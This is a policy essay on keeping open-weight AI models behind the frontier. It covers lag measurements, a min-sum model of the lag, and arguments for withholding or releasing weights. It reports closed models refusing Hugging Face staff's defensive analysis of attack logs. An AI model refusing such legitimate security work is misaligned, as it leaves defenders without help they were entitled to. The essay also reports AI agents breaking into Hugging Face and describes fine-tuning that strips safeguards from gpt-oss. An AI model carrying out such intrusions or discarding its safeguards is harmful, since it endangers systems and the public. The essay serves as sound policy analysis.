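# Policies to keep open-weight AI models behind the frontier

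## What the gap is and how a policy can change it

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on text, images and other data. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file for download, and their models are called *open-weight*. Others keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). These models are called *closed*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are closed, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Google sells access to Gemini, which is closed, and publishes the weights of a family of smaller models, Gemma.

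The *frontier* consists of the most capable models at a given date. Since 2023, the frontier models have nearly always been closed, and open-weight models have followed some months behind. The *lag* is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Governments have begun to write rules that could lengthen or shorten this lag, either deliberately or as a side effect. Judging those rules requires measuring the lag and explaining what determines its length.

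### Users whom no provider supervises

The lag matters to policy because developers have less control over how people use open-weight models than closed ones. According to TIME in 2024, the makers of closed models set the terms of access to prevent harmful uses. They can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to a person who runs the model on hardware they choose. Such a person is an *uncontrolled user*. They can also train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

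Many people who use open-weight models are not uncontrolled in this sense, because they rent the model from a hosting company such as Fireworks or Together, which could monitor them much as OpenAI monitors its customers. Hardware also limits who can run a model themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up a terabyte, far more than a consumer graphics card holds. *Open-weight models*, an index of Epoch AI's research on the subject, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer cards match the frontier within a year. So a user with a home computer faces a longer lag than a user with a rack of servers. Licences matter less. Some developers forbid commercial use or certain other uses, but the weights run just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

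### Training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out powerful models need a quantity that they can write into a statute, and most have chosen *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI estimates its training compute as 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters count in this calculation. Databricks' DBRX has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

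Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer discloses the inputs. OpenAI did not disclose them for GPT-4, and Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, which includes the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Compute is also a loose guide to capability. Microsoft's Phi-4, an open-weight model released in December 2024, scores about the same on Epoch's general index as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and used about forty times as much compute. Epoch's estimates for the leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026 also fall below 10^25.

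### How long the lag is

The most useful general estimates of the lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and the best closed scores from January 2023 onwards. For each level of the index, it measured how much later open-weight models reached it than closed models. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded to three, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap between the two scores on a given date averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

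The second estimate, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, covers 1 January to 28 May of that year. This time Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and measured how far back one has to go to find a frontier model that was not significantly better. The average was four months, or 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

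The newer average gap is slightly larger, as Epoch says, but this is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months lies well inside the first estimate's interval, and the two estimates used different windows and procedures.

Earlier estimates of the lag were longer. Epoch AI's first report on the question, in 2024, put it at about one year, and TIME gave the example behind that number: Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But Epoch's later index put the same Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best closed model and one month old. Both findings can be true because the frontier had hardly moved. The index scores GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B at 129 with a margin of several points. Because the frontier rose only four points in those 15 months, a small error in a model's score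 can change the estimated lag by a year.

Whether a policy meets a target set in months depends partly on how fast the frontier advances. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advanced by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A model 8 points behind would have been a year behind at the old pace and is six or seven months behind at the new one. Some of the apparent catching up since 2024 is therefore due to the frontier's faster pace, which makes the same gap in points equal to fewer months.

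### Why eight points came out as four months

The last calculation differs from Epoch AI's own result of four months. At 15 points a year, 8 points take 6.4 months. At 14 points a year, Epoch's more recent figure for the pace since September 2024, they take 6.9 months.

The reason is Epoch AI's rule for deciding that an open-weight model has caught up. Index scores carry error, so Epoch recomputes the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as level with an older frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these resamplings. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average would be six months, which is close to what the points imply.

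The last day of the window, 28 May 2026, shows how the rule works. The best open-weight model on the index that day was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The frontier had passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so the lag by central scores was a little over six months. But if Kimi K2.6 beats both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, from December) in one resampling out of twenty, both count as matched. The lag is then measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, and is under four months.

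Epoch's lenient rule avoids treating a statistical tie as a deficit, but it also lets noise shorten the measured lag. A model with fewer test results has a wider margin of error, so it can plausibly equal more frontier models. Six months is the better central estimate of how long it takes uncontrolled users to obtain what the frontier had, and four months is roughly the shortest lag the data don't rule out.

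The lag also varies over time, so no single figure fully describes it. It drops when a strong open-weight model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. In Epoch AI's scores to mid-August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scores 157.3, about 5 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. The frontier had passed that level on 5 March. Going by central scores, the lag was a bit over four months when Kimi K3 came out and more than five by mid-August.

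The measured gap also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that tracks the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the earliest closed model with the same score. By this measure, the lag peaked near 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches GPT-5.4's score, which puts it 3.4 months behind. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 is more than 4 points below GPT-5.4, and the frontier had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier.

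### Public and private benchmarks

Most of the tests behind these indices are public, so a developer can raise its model's scores by training it on the questions, or on close imitations, without making it better at much else. Private benchmarks make this harder because their makers keep the questions secret.

In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a score level and the first open-weight model crossing it, with levels usually set 5 percentage points apart on each benchmark. The comparison uses about 110 such crossings. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since, whereas the Artificial Analysis index shows the opposite trend.

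Part of the difference could be measurement error. To keep their questions secret, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty installation there can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had partial access to supposedly private questions, which would make their crossings earlier. Both errors inflate the gap measured on private tests. Few benchmarks have been run on every relevant model, so someone also had to judge case by case whether the first recorded crossing was really the first.

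Still, it is credible that the gap is wider on private tests. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers tune harder for public ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from 2025, found the same pattern on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, and 11 months after OpenAI's o1-preview they had still not matched the o1 generation. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at about 7 months on a newer test, in which models interpret photographs of half-built furniture. It estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capability.

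Epoch's second reason for suspecting an underestimate is that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and an index can rank only models that outsiders have been able to test. Overall, four months is a low estimate of the general lag. Six to seven months fits the evidence better, and eight to ten is plausible on tasks that nobody could train for.

### The smallest sum

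What sets the lag? Every developer that might publish weights has to do two things. It has to reach the level that the frontier reached earlier, and it has to decide to publish. Let developer *i* need *c* months to match the frontier (its catch-up time) and then wait *d* months before it publishes (its waiting time). Its open-weight model arrives *c* + *d* months after the frontier model. Uncontrolled users need only one such model, so the lag is the smallest sum among all developers:

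lag = minimum over *i* of (*c*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ)

Developer A might need 4 months to catch up with the frontier and then publish its weights immediately, while developer B might need only 3 months but then withhold its weights for a year.

| Situation | A: *c* + *d* | B: *c* + *d* | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 4 |
| B waits two years instead of one | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 24 = 27 | 4 |
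| A waits 6 months | 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 10 |
| A stops publishing for good | none | 3 + 12 = 15 | 15 |
| B publishes at once | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |

Lengthening B's wait doesn't change the gap, however strict the rule or capable B is, because users already have A's model. Each month added to A's wait widens the gap by a month until A's sum reaches B's, after which further delay by A has no effect. A measure against the earliest publisher can therefore widen the gap by no more than the time between its release and the next developer's. If there were a third developer at 5 + 0, removing A altogether would add only one month.

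Index scores supply a real case close to B's numbers. In Epoch AI's data the frontier reached a score of 142.4 in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Google got there with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, about three and a half months later. It gave away a model of that level, Gemma 4 31B, on 2 April 2026, after another twelve months. Its sum was about fifteen and a half months. Alibaba, meanwhile, had published a Qwen3 reasoning model with a score of 144.8 on 25 July 2025, seven months after o1. The lag at that level was seven months, and it would have been seven months if Google had never released Gemma 4. (Gemma 4 is a different model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the twelve months measure how long Google took to give away an equal score. The scores themselves are uncertain by two or three points.)

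The formula treats each developer's catch-up time as independent, but rivals can study and build on published weights. If A stops publishing, B and the others may also become slower, and the lag then grows by more than the table shows. Waiting time can also vary between models from the same company. Alibaba published that Qwen3 model but has offered others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its API.

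### What a policy can act on

Some policies act on the waiting time *d*. A release threshold forbids or sets conditions on publishing models above a certain level of compute or tested capability, which lengthens the wait for every developer it binds. An export licence for weights would also lengthen the wait, and duties that make publication expensive may do so without mentioning delay. Subsidies for open releases shorten it. The effect of each policy depends first on whether it covers the developer with the smallest sum, and then on which developer has the next smallest.

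Other policies act on the catch-up time *c*. They include restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and measures against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. These policies have an advantage over release rules when many developers depend on the same chips or copy from the same closed models, because one measure then raises many sums at once and leaves no runner-up close behind. However, a follower that depends on neither keeps its old sum, which limits how much the gap can grow.

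The same formula covers the security of closed weights. A frontier developer is also an entry in the list, with a catch-up time of zero and a wait it intends to be endless. If someone steals its weights and posts them after two months, the lag at that level becomes two months, whatever the rules for open developers. If the thief keeps the weights private, the public lag doesn't change, but one uncontrolled user has the frontier model. Protecting closed weights keeps theft from shortening the lag, but it cannot make the lag longer than open developers already make it.

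A government or company can also limit who may use the best closed model. This does not directly change the lag as defined here, which runs from the date the model exists, but it reduces the lead of lawful users over uncontrolled ones. Suppose the best closed model stands 5 points above the best open-weight model and anyone can subscribe to it. A hospital's security team then has a 5-point lead over an attacker who runs open weights. If the developer reserves that model for a few selected customers and offers everyone else one that is 3 points weaker, the hospital's lead falls to 2 points, while the attacker's capability stays the same. Restricted access can also slow distillation, which needs a steady supply of the closed model's answers. The same restriction may therefore lengthen open developers' catch-up time while taking capability away from the people it is supposed to protect.

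## The cases for withholding and for releasing powerful weights

Any rule that makes developers wait longer to publish weights assumes that some weights are too dangerous to publish, at least for now. People on both sides accept that a developer cannot recall published weights and that users can alter them. They disagree about how much a published model adds to existing dangers and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

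### Why withhold

A developer can correct most mistakes with a closed model by patching it, tightening its filters or switching it off. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the developer loses this ability once the weights are published. The developer cannot make anyone install a safer version, and people who want the model for an attack have a reason to keep the flawed one.

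Seger and colleagues also worry about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Besides removing safeguards, fine-tuning can strengthen a dangerous skill that was weak when the developer tested the model, so a model that tested well before release may still become dangerous afterwards. They also doubt that the good record of open-source software carries over to AI. Flaws in a model take more time and money to investigate than flaws in ordinary code, often have no simple fix, and remain in the products that others have built on it.

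In 2023 they thought that existing models had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin. They recommended withholding only some highly capable future models, "at least initially", because publication could become safe once society had better defences. The delay would give society time to prepare, which later writers call an adaptation buffer. In the meantime, a developer could release a model in stages or give researchers and auditors supervised access to it.

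In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, compare weights to the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. They think it implausible that AI companies can protect their weights from a superpower's spies. Publication worries them more than such theft because it would also arm terrorists, whom they consider far more likely than states to build biological weapons. They propose an international agreement that forbids releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

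Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, restated the case on 27 July 2026 in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. In his main example of a dangerous capability, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He concedes that this would work only if China took part.

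### A fixed compute limit

A government that accepts this case still has to decide which weights to withhold. The simplest rule is a legal threshold for training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, above which nobody may publish a model's weights. The developer knows before training starts whether it may release the model. The regulator needs records of the training run but doesn't need a laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities.

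A limit on size works the same way. A 2023 United States executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is about 90 times larger, both meet that criterion.

Compute and size are easy to check because they are inputs, but the danger depends on what the model can do. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B but allowed Phi-4, which matches it on Epoch AI's index. By Epoch's estimates, it would also have allowed the leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026. A fixed limit also becomes less effective as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute.

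### A capability test before release

The alternative is to test what the model can do. Since users can remove a model's safeguards, the tester has to examine what an attacker could make from the published weights. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could.

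They imagined a technically skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train a published one further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of the training material was laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

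OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for testing. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model to the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It beat the human expert baseline on written questions about the stages of building a biological weapon, but did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well on these as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than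 the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, no model completed a task without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws can make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network probably cannot.

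OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's High capability threshold. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights.

The study is a good template for a legal test because it measures the model after alteration. Testing the altered model also answers an objection, described by Tech Policy Press, that reviewing open-weight models is pointless when users can strip out their safeguards within minutes. But OpenAI tested its own product and judged the result itself. Wallace and colleagues list technical limits too. Their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a determined attacker might get further. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes those rivals look weaker than they are and exaggerates what gpt-oss added. A test at release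 also cannot measure the effect of better alteration methods developed later, which attackers can apply to the same weights for as long as the weights are useful.

### A limit relative to the best open model

OpenAI's relative question can serve as a rule by itself. The rule would let a developer publish any model with capability up to *B* + *m*, where *B* is the capability of the best open-weight model and *m* is a permitted margin. If the margin is zero, a developer can match but not exceed the best open-weight model.

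Suppose the best open-weight model scores 150. The law binds developers A and B, but developer C works in a country without such a law.

| Event | Limit with no margin | Limit with a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 152 |
| A publishes at its limit | 150 | 154 |
| B publishes at its limit | 150 | 156 |
| C publishes a model that scores 160 | 160 | 162 |

With no margin, A and B can never raise the limit, but C raises it by 10 points in a day. The limit always equals the score of the best model that anyone has published, so it rises with whichever developer is least restrained. For example, the best open-weight score on Epoch's index rose from 151.6 in late May 2026 to 157.3 by the end of July, after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. An American law of this kind would have stopped a developer from releasing a model at 157 in May but allowed it in August, because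 of Moonshot's decision to publish.

A margin also lets developers who all obey the law raise the limit together. Four releases, each 2 points better than the last, add up to 8 points, which was the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could take open-weight models to High or beyond, so they advise developers to judge absolute risk as well. An absolute ceiling would hold back A and B but not C, and once C has passed the ceiling, holding A and B below it protects much less.

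### A fixed delay behind the frontier

A fixed delay lets a developer publish a model once a set time has passed since a closed model first reached the same level of capability. If the delay is 12 months, a developer that needs 4 months to catch up has to wait another 8. A developer that already waits a year is unaffected. Every model can eventually be published, and the limit on capability rises as fast as the frontier does.

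A regulator has to decide when the frontier reached a given level before it can time a delay from that date, and index scores are too noisy to settle this. The frontier passed the level of Kimi K2.6 on 18 November 2025 by central scores and on 5 February 2026 by Epoch's more lenient rule, so a six-month delay would have ended on either 18 May or 5 August 2026. A single delay also doesn't suit every danger, because software companies can sometimes issue a patch within weeks, while a vaccine takes far longer.

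OpenAI imposed a delay of this sort on itself in 2019, when it waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version (Commey, 2026). Commey's paper, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses mathematics to analyse a delay in which selected defenders get the model first and everyone else gets it later. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they finish installing their protection before the public release and before skilled attackers obtain a comparable model by another route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release.

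Let the defenders finish at an average rate of μ times a year and the attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ. If both events are equally likely to happen in any month, however long one has waited already, the chance that the window works is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's starting assumption for λ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), a six-month window works 52% of the time and a one-year window 64%. No window can work more than 68% of the time, because in the remaining cases the attackers find their substitute first. These rates are assumed, not measured, but they show why a longer delay brings smaller and smaller gains when attackers have other routes.

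### Marginal risk

The case for release starts from those other routes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that an open-weight model should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the harm it enables beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible, rather than by all the harm a person could do with it. If a would-be attacker can find the same recipe with a search engine, withholding the model does not prevent the harm.

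*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk that a release would add. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the release would add, judges how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For a claim that a model helps people make a pathogen, an analyst might compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, and then ask whether the companies that sell synthetic DNA would catch the additional attempts.

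In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, scams and disinformation, and found that most earlier studies had not measured marginal risk. They judged this risk low for some uses, such as the automated search for software flaws, but expected the answer to change as models and defences changed. A lack of evidence of marginal risk does not show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who would restrict publication, while people who worry about irreversible harm would put it on the publisher.

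The benefits they describe come from the same properties as the risks. Because anyone can run an open-weight model locally, a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can inspect its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, after the maker of a closed model would have retired it. Many organisations, not just a few developers, can decide what the model may say. Kapoor and colleagues caution that much research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that developers of open models usually lack the records of user behaviour that help closed developers improve theirs.

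In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, came to a similar view. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*. A ban then would also have kept researchers and regulators from learning how the models behave in use. But the NTIA wanted the government to continuously collect and evaluate evidence and be able to act quickly, possibly by limiting access to weights. Its advice was about the models of 2024 and didn't rule out a threshold later.

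In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to nonproliferation as a strategy, not only to particular thresholds. They argue that as training becomes cheaper, more people can build a given capability, and keeping it from all of them would take increasingly intrusive measures. They add that nonproliferation leaves society dependent on a few models and vulnerable if weights leak. They would focus on defences where harm occurs, such as securing software, because these work whichever model the attacker has.

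Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that such defences have always worked alongside controls on materials, and that restrictions on fissile material have been worthwhile even though some of it gets smuggled out. But the comparison is weaker for model weights, because a smuggler who obtains uranium has a limited supply to divide, whereas one person who obtains a file of weights can copy it for everybody.

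### The letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. Kimi K3 had come out eight days earlier, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) connects the letter to both.

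The signatories' case is mainly economic. Open weights let a company use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. Open weights also keep customers from being locked in to one supplier and create competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers. On safety, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers' models, that many outside experts will find flaws that one company would miss, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to provide more computing power for researchers and startups and to avoid "premature restrictions".

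Anthropic did not sign, but reports differ on whether OpenAI and Google did, because the list grew. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version from the first day, has 25 names and includes neither company. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all missing. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, says that OpenAI and Google joined on Saturday, 25 July. TechRadar described the list when it had OpenAI's name but not yet Google's. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the later version with more than 270 names by 3 August, includes both. It lists "Google", with no separate entry for the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

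In his statement three days after the letter, Amodei accepted its points about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. The letter offers little evidence for either claim. It relies mainly on the history of open-source software, a comparison that Seger and colleagues had already questioned.

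### Attackers, defenders and substitutes

Commey's model helps to clarify what the two sides disagree about. Restriction delays only people who have no other route to the capability. In the model's baseline, without a release, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders, such as a small hospital's security staff, at 0.70. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have a comparable model. Publishing the weights at the start gives everyone one, so it raises those shares by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

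A third group of people would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never steal or distil one. They have almost no other route, so publication raises their chance of getting the model by nearly 100 percentage points. Advocates of release tend to have the skilled attackers in mind, while advocates of withholding tend to think of the opportunists and the lone terrorist, so both can be right about the group they are considering.

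Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with the default safeguards left in came out best in 44% of them, a window for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. But these shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Permanent control came out best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. A government cannot choose a policy from these results, but it can use them to identify what it would have to measure, such as how fast defenders turn access into working protection.

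The best recent example for advocates of release is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. When its staff set out to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, the closed models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. The attack also came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model, so keeping its weights closed had not prevented it.

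An advocate of withholding can reply that closed developers could give verified security teams a version that does not refuse, which would have met the need without making it available to anyone else. Commey also cautions that the incident is not evidence that publishing weights would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face recommended both putting safeguards on hosted models and keeping a vetted open-weight model in reserve for work that those safeguards block.

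Biology is the harder case for release because a defender with the same model cannot produce and distribute a vaccine as fast as an attacker can spread a virus. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* counters that attackers are not held back by a lack of written information. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and screening may catch an order for dangerous DNA. The gpt-oss results partly support this, since the altered model did better on written questions than on correcting laboratory procedures. But they also show that the obstacle can shrink, because finding faults in a procedure is part of the practical skill an attacker needs. The paper also argues that foreign open-weight models will stay available whatever American policy is, but this applies only to capabilities those models already have.

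Anthropic itself used the argument from substitutes in June 2026, when the United States government placed an export control on two of its closed models. The company objected that other models already offered the capability in question. The Next Web points out that the July letter makes the same case for open weights. Amodei's position is still consistent if he applies the argument only to capabilities that are already available, because his demand for testing concerns new ones, which have no substitute yet.

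The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Even by Seger and colleagues' reasoning, there is little reason to restrict a model that adds nothing to what uncontrolled users already have. A model that would be the first to give those users expert help with a pandemic virus would have a high marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues' method. The releases in between are difficult because each is only slightly more capable than the last, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will add serious risk.

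### Who would gain

Many of the participants have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to other developers' open-weight models through their cloud services, and many signatories want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. The hosting companies Fireworks and Together signed the letter too. Startups depend on the models for their products. The Atlantic Council cites a separate letter of 22 July from the startup investor Y Combinator, whose survey found that nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models. The Atlantic Council article, which argues for regulating "conduct, not code", discloses that its author is a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments.

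On the other side, cheap open-weight models force closed developers to lower their prices. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei denies a commercial motive and says protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

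Dean Ball of OpenAI has turned the commercial worry into a policy argument, saying that if free models take the customers, nobody will be able to pay for the next frontier model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch have decided the frontier model is not worth its price. It adds that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is far ahead and valuable and that open-weight models will remove the reason to invest in it. But customers may value the frontier model and still stop paying if they expect a free equivalent in four months. A shorter lag gives a developer less time to earn back the cost of training, whatever the size of its lead at launch.

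Although these interests don't show that any argument is wrong, they are a reason not to let a developer be the only judge of its own release, as OpenAI was with gpt-oss, and not to let its competitors judge it either.

### A trade of antitrust protection for open releases

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a policy that gives something to both sides. American AI companies want to cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so they have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect such cooperation from liability. The proposal would grant it on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its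 risks.

The think tank is concerned that developers around the world are building on Chinese models. These made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. It blames this partly on American companies' irregular releases, since a business cannot plan around models that may never come out. It also blames price, and expects regular American releases to make hosting companies compete on price for those models, as they already do for Chinese ones.

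This schedule would set a maximum wait, whereas a fixed delay sets a minimum. For a frontier developer, only the length of the wait matters. Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind the frontier in the first half of 2026. If an American company released weights a year after its own frontier model, the lag between open models and the frontier would not change, but customers could already download a better model from China. If it released them after three months, its model would be more capable than the Chinese ones, but uncontrolled users would get that level of capability three or four months sooner.

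According to the proposal, the zone is narrow, since a release has to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not expose the company's intellectual property. The zone is somewhat wider if a model can win on qualities other than capability. In a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. Licences also matter to businesses, and 81% of the larger Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American releases. An American company could therefore match the best Chinese model, license it freely and publish on a fixed date without moving the open frontier.

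The independent evaluation would distinguish this plan from the gpt-oss release, but its value depends on the standard the evaluator applies. If the evaluator checks only whether the model exceeds existing open-weight models, the limit would rise with every Chinese release. Under an absolute standard, the evaluator might have to refuse a scheduled release when a stronger Chinese model was already available for download. A company that dislikes the terms could also decline the safe harbour and withhold its weights.

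## United States rules that control closed models and exempt open ones

The United States has restricted closed models more than once while exempting published weights. It first did so in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the framework on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. Much of the framework limited where companies could send advanced chips, but it also added an export control on model weights that covered only closed models.

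### The control on closed weights

Exporters check a numbered list of goods and technologies to see whether they need a licence. The framework added entry 4E091 to this list, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The FLOP count included fine-tuning as well as the original training, but not collecting and preparing data. An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights from the United States to any other country, or from one foreign country to another.

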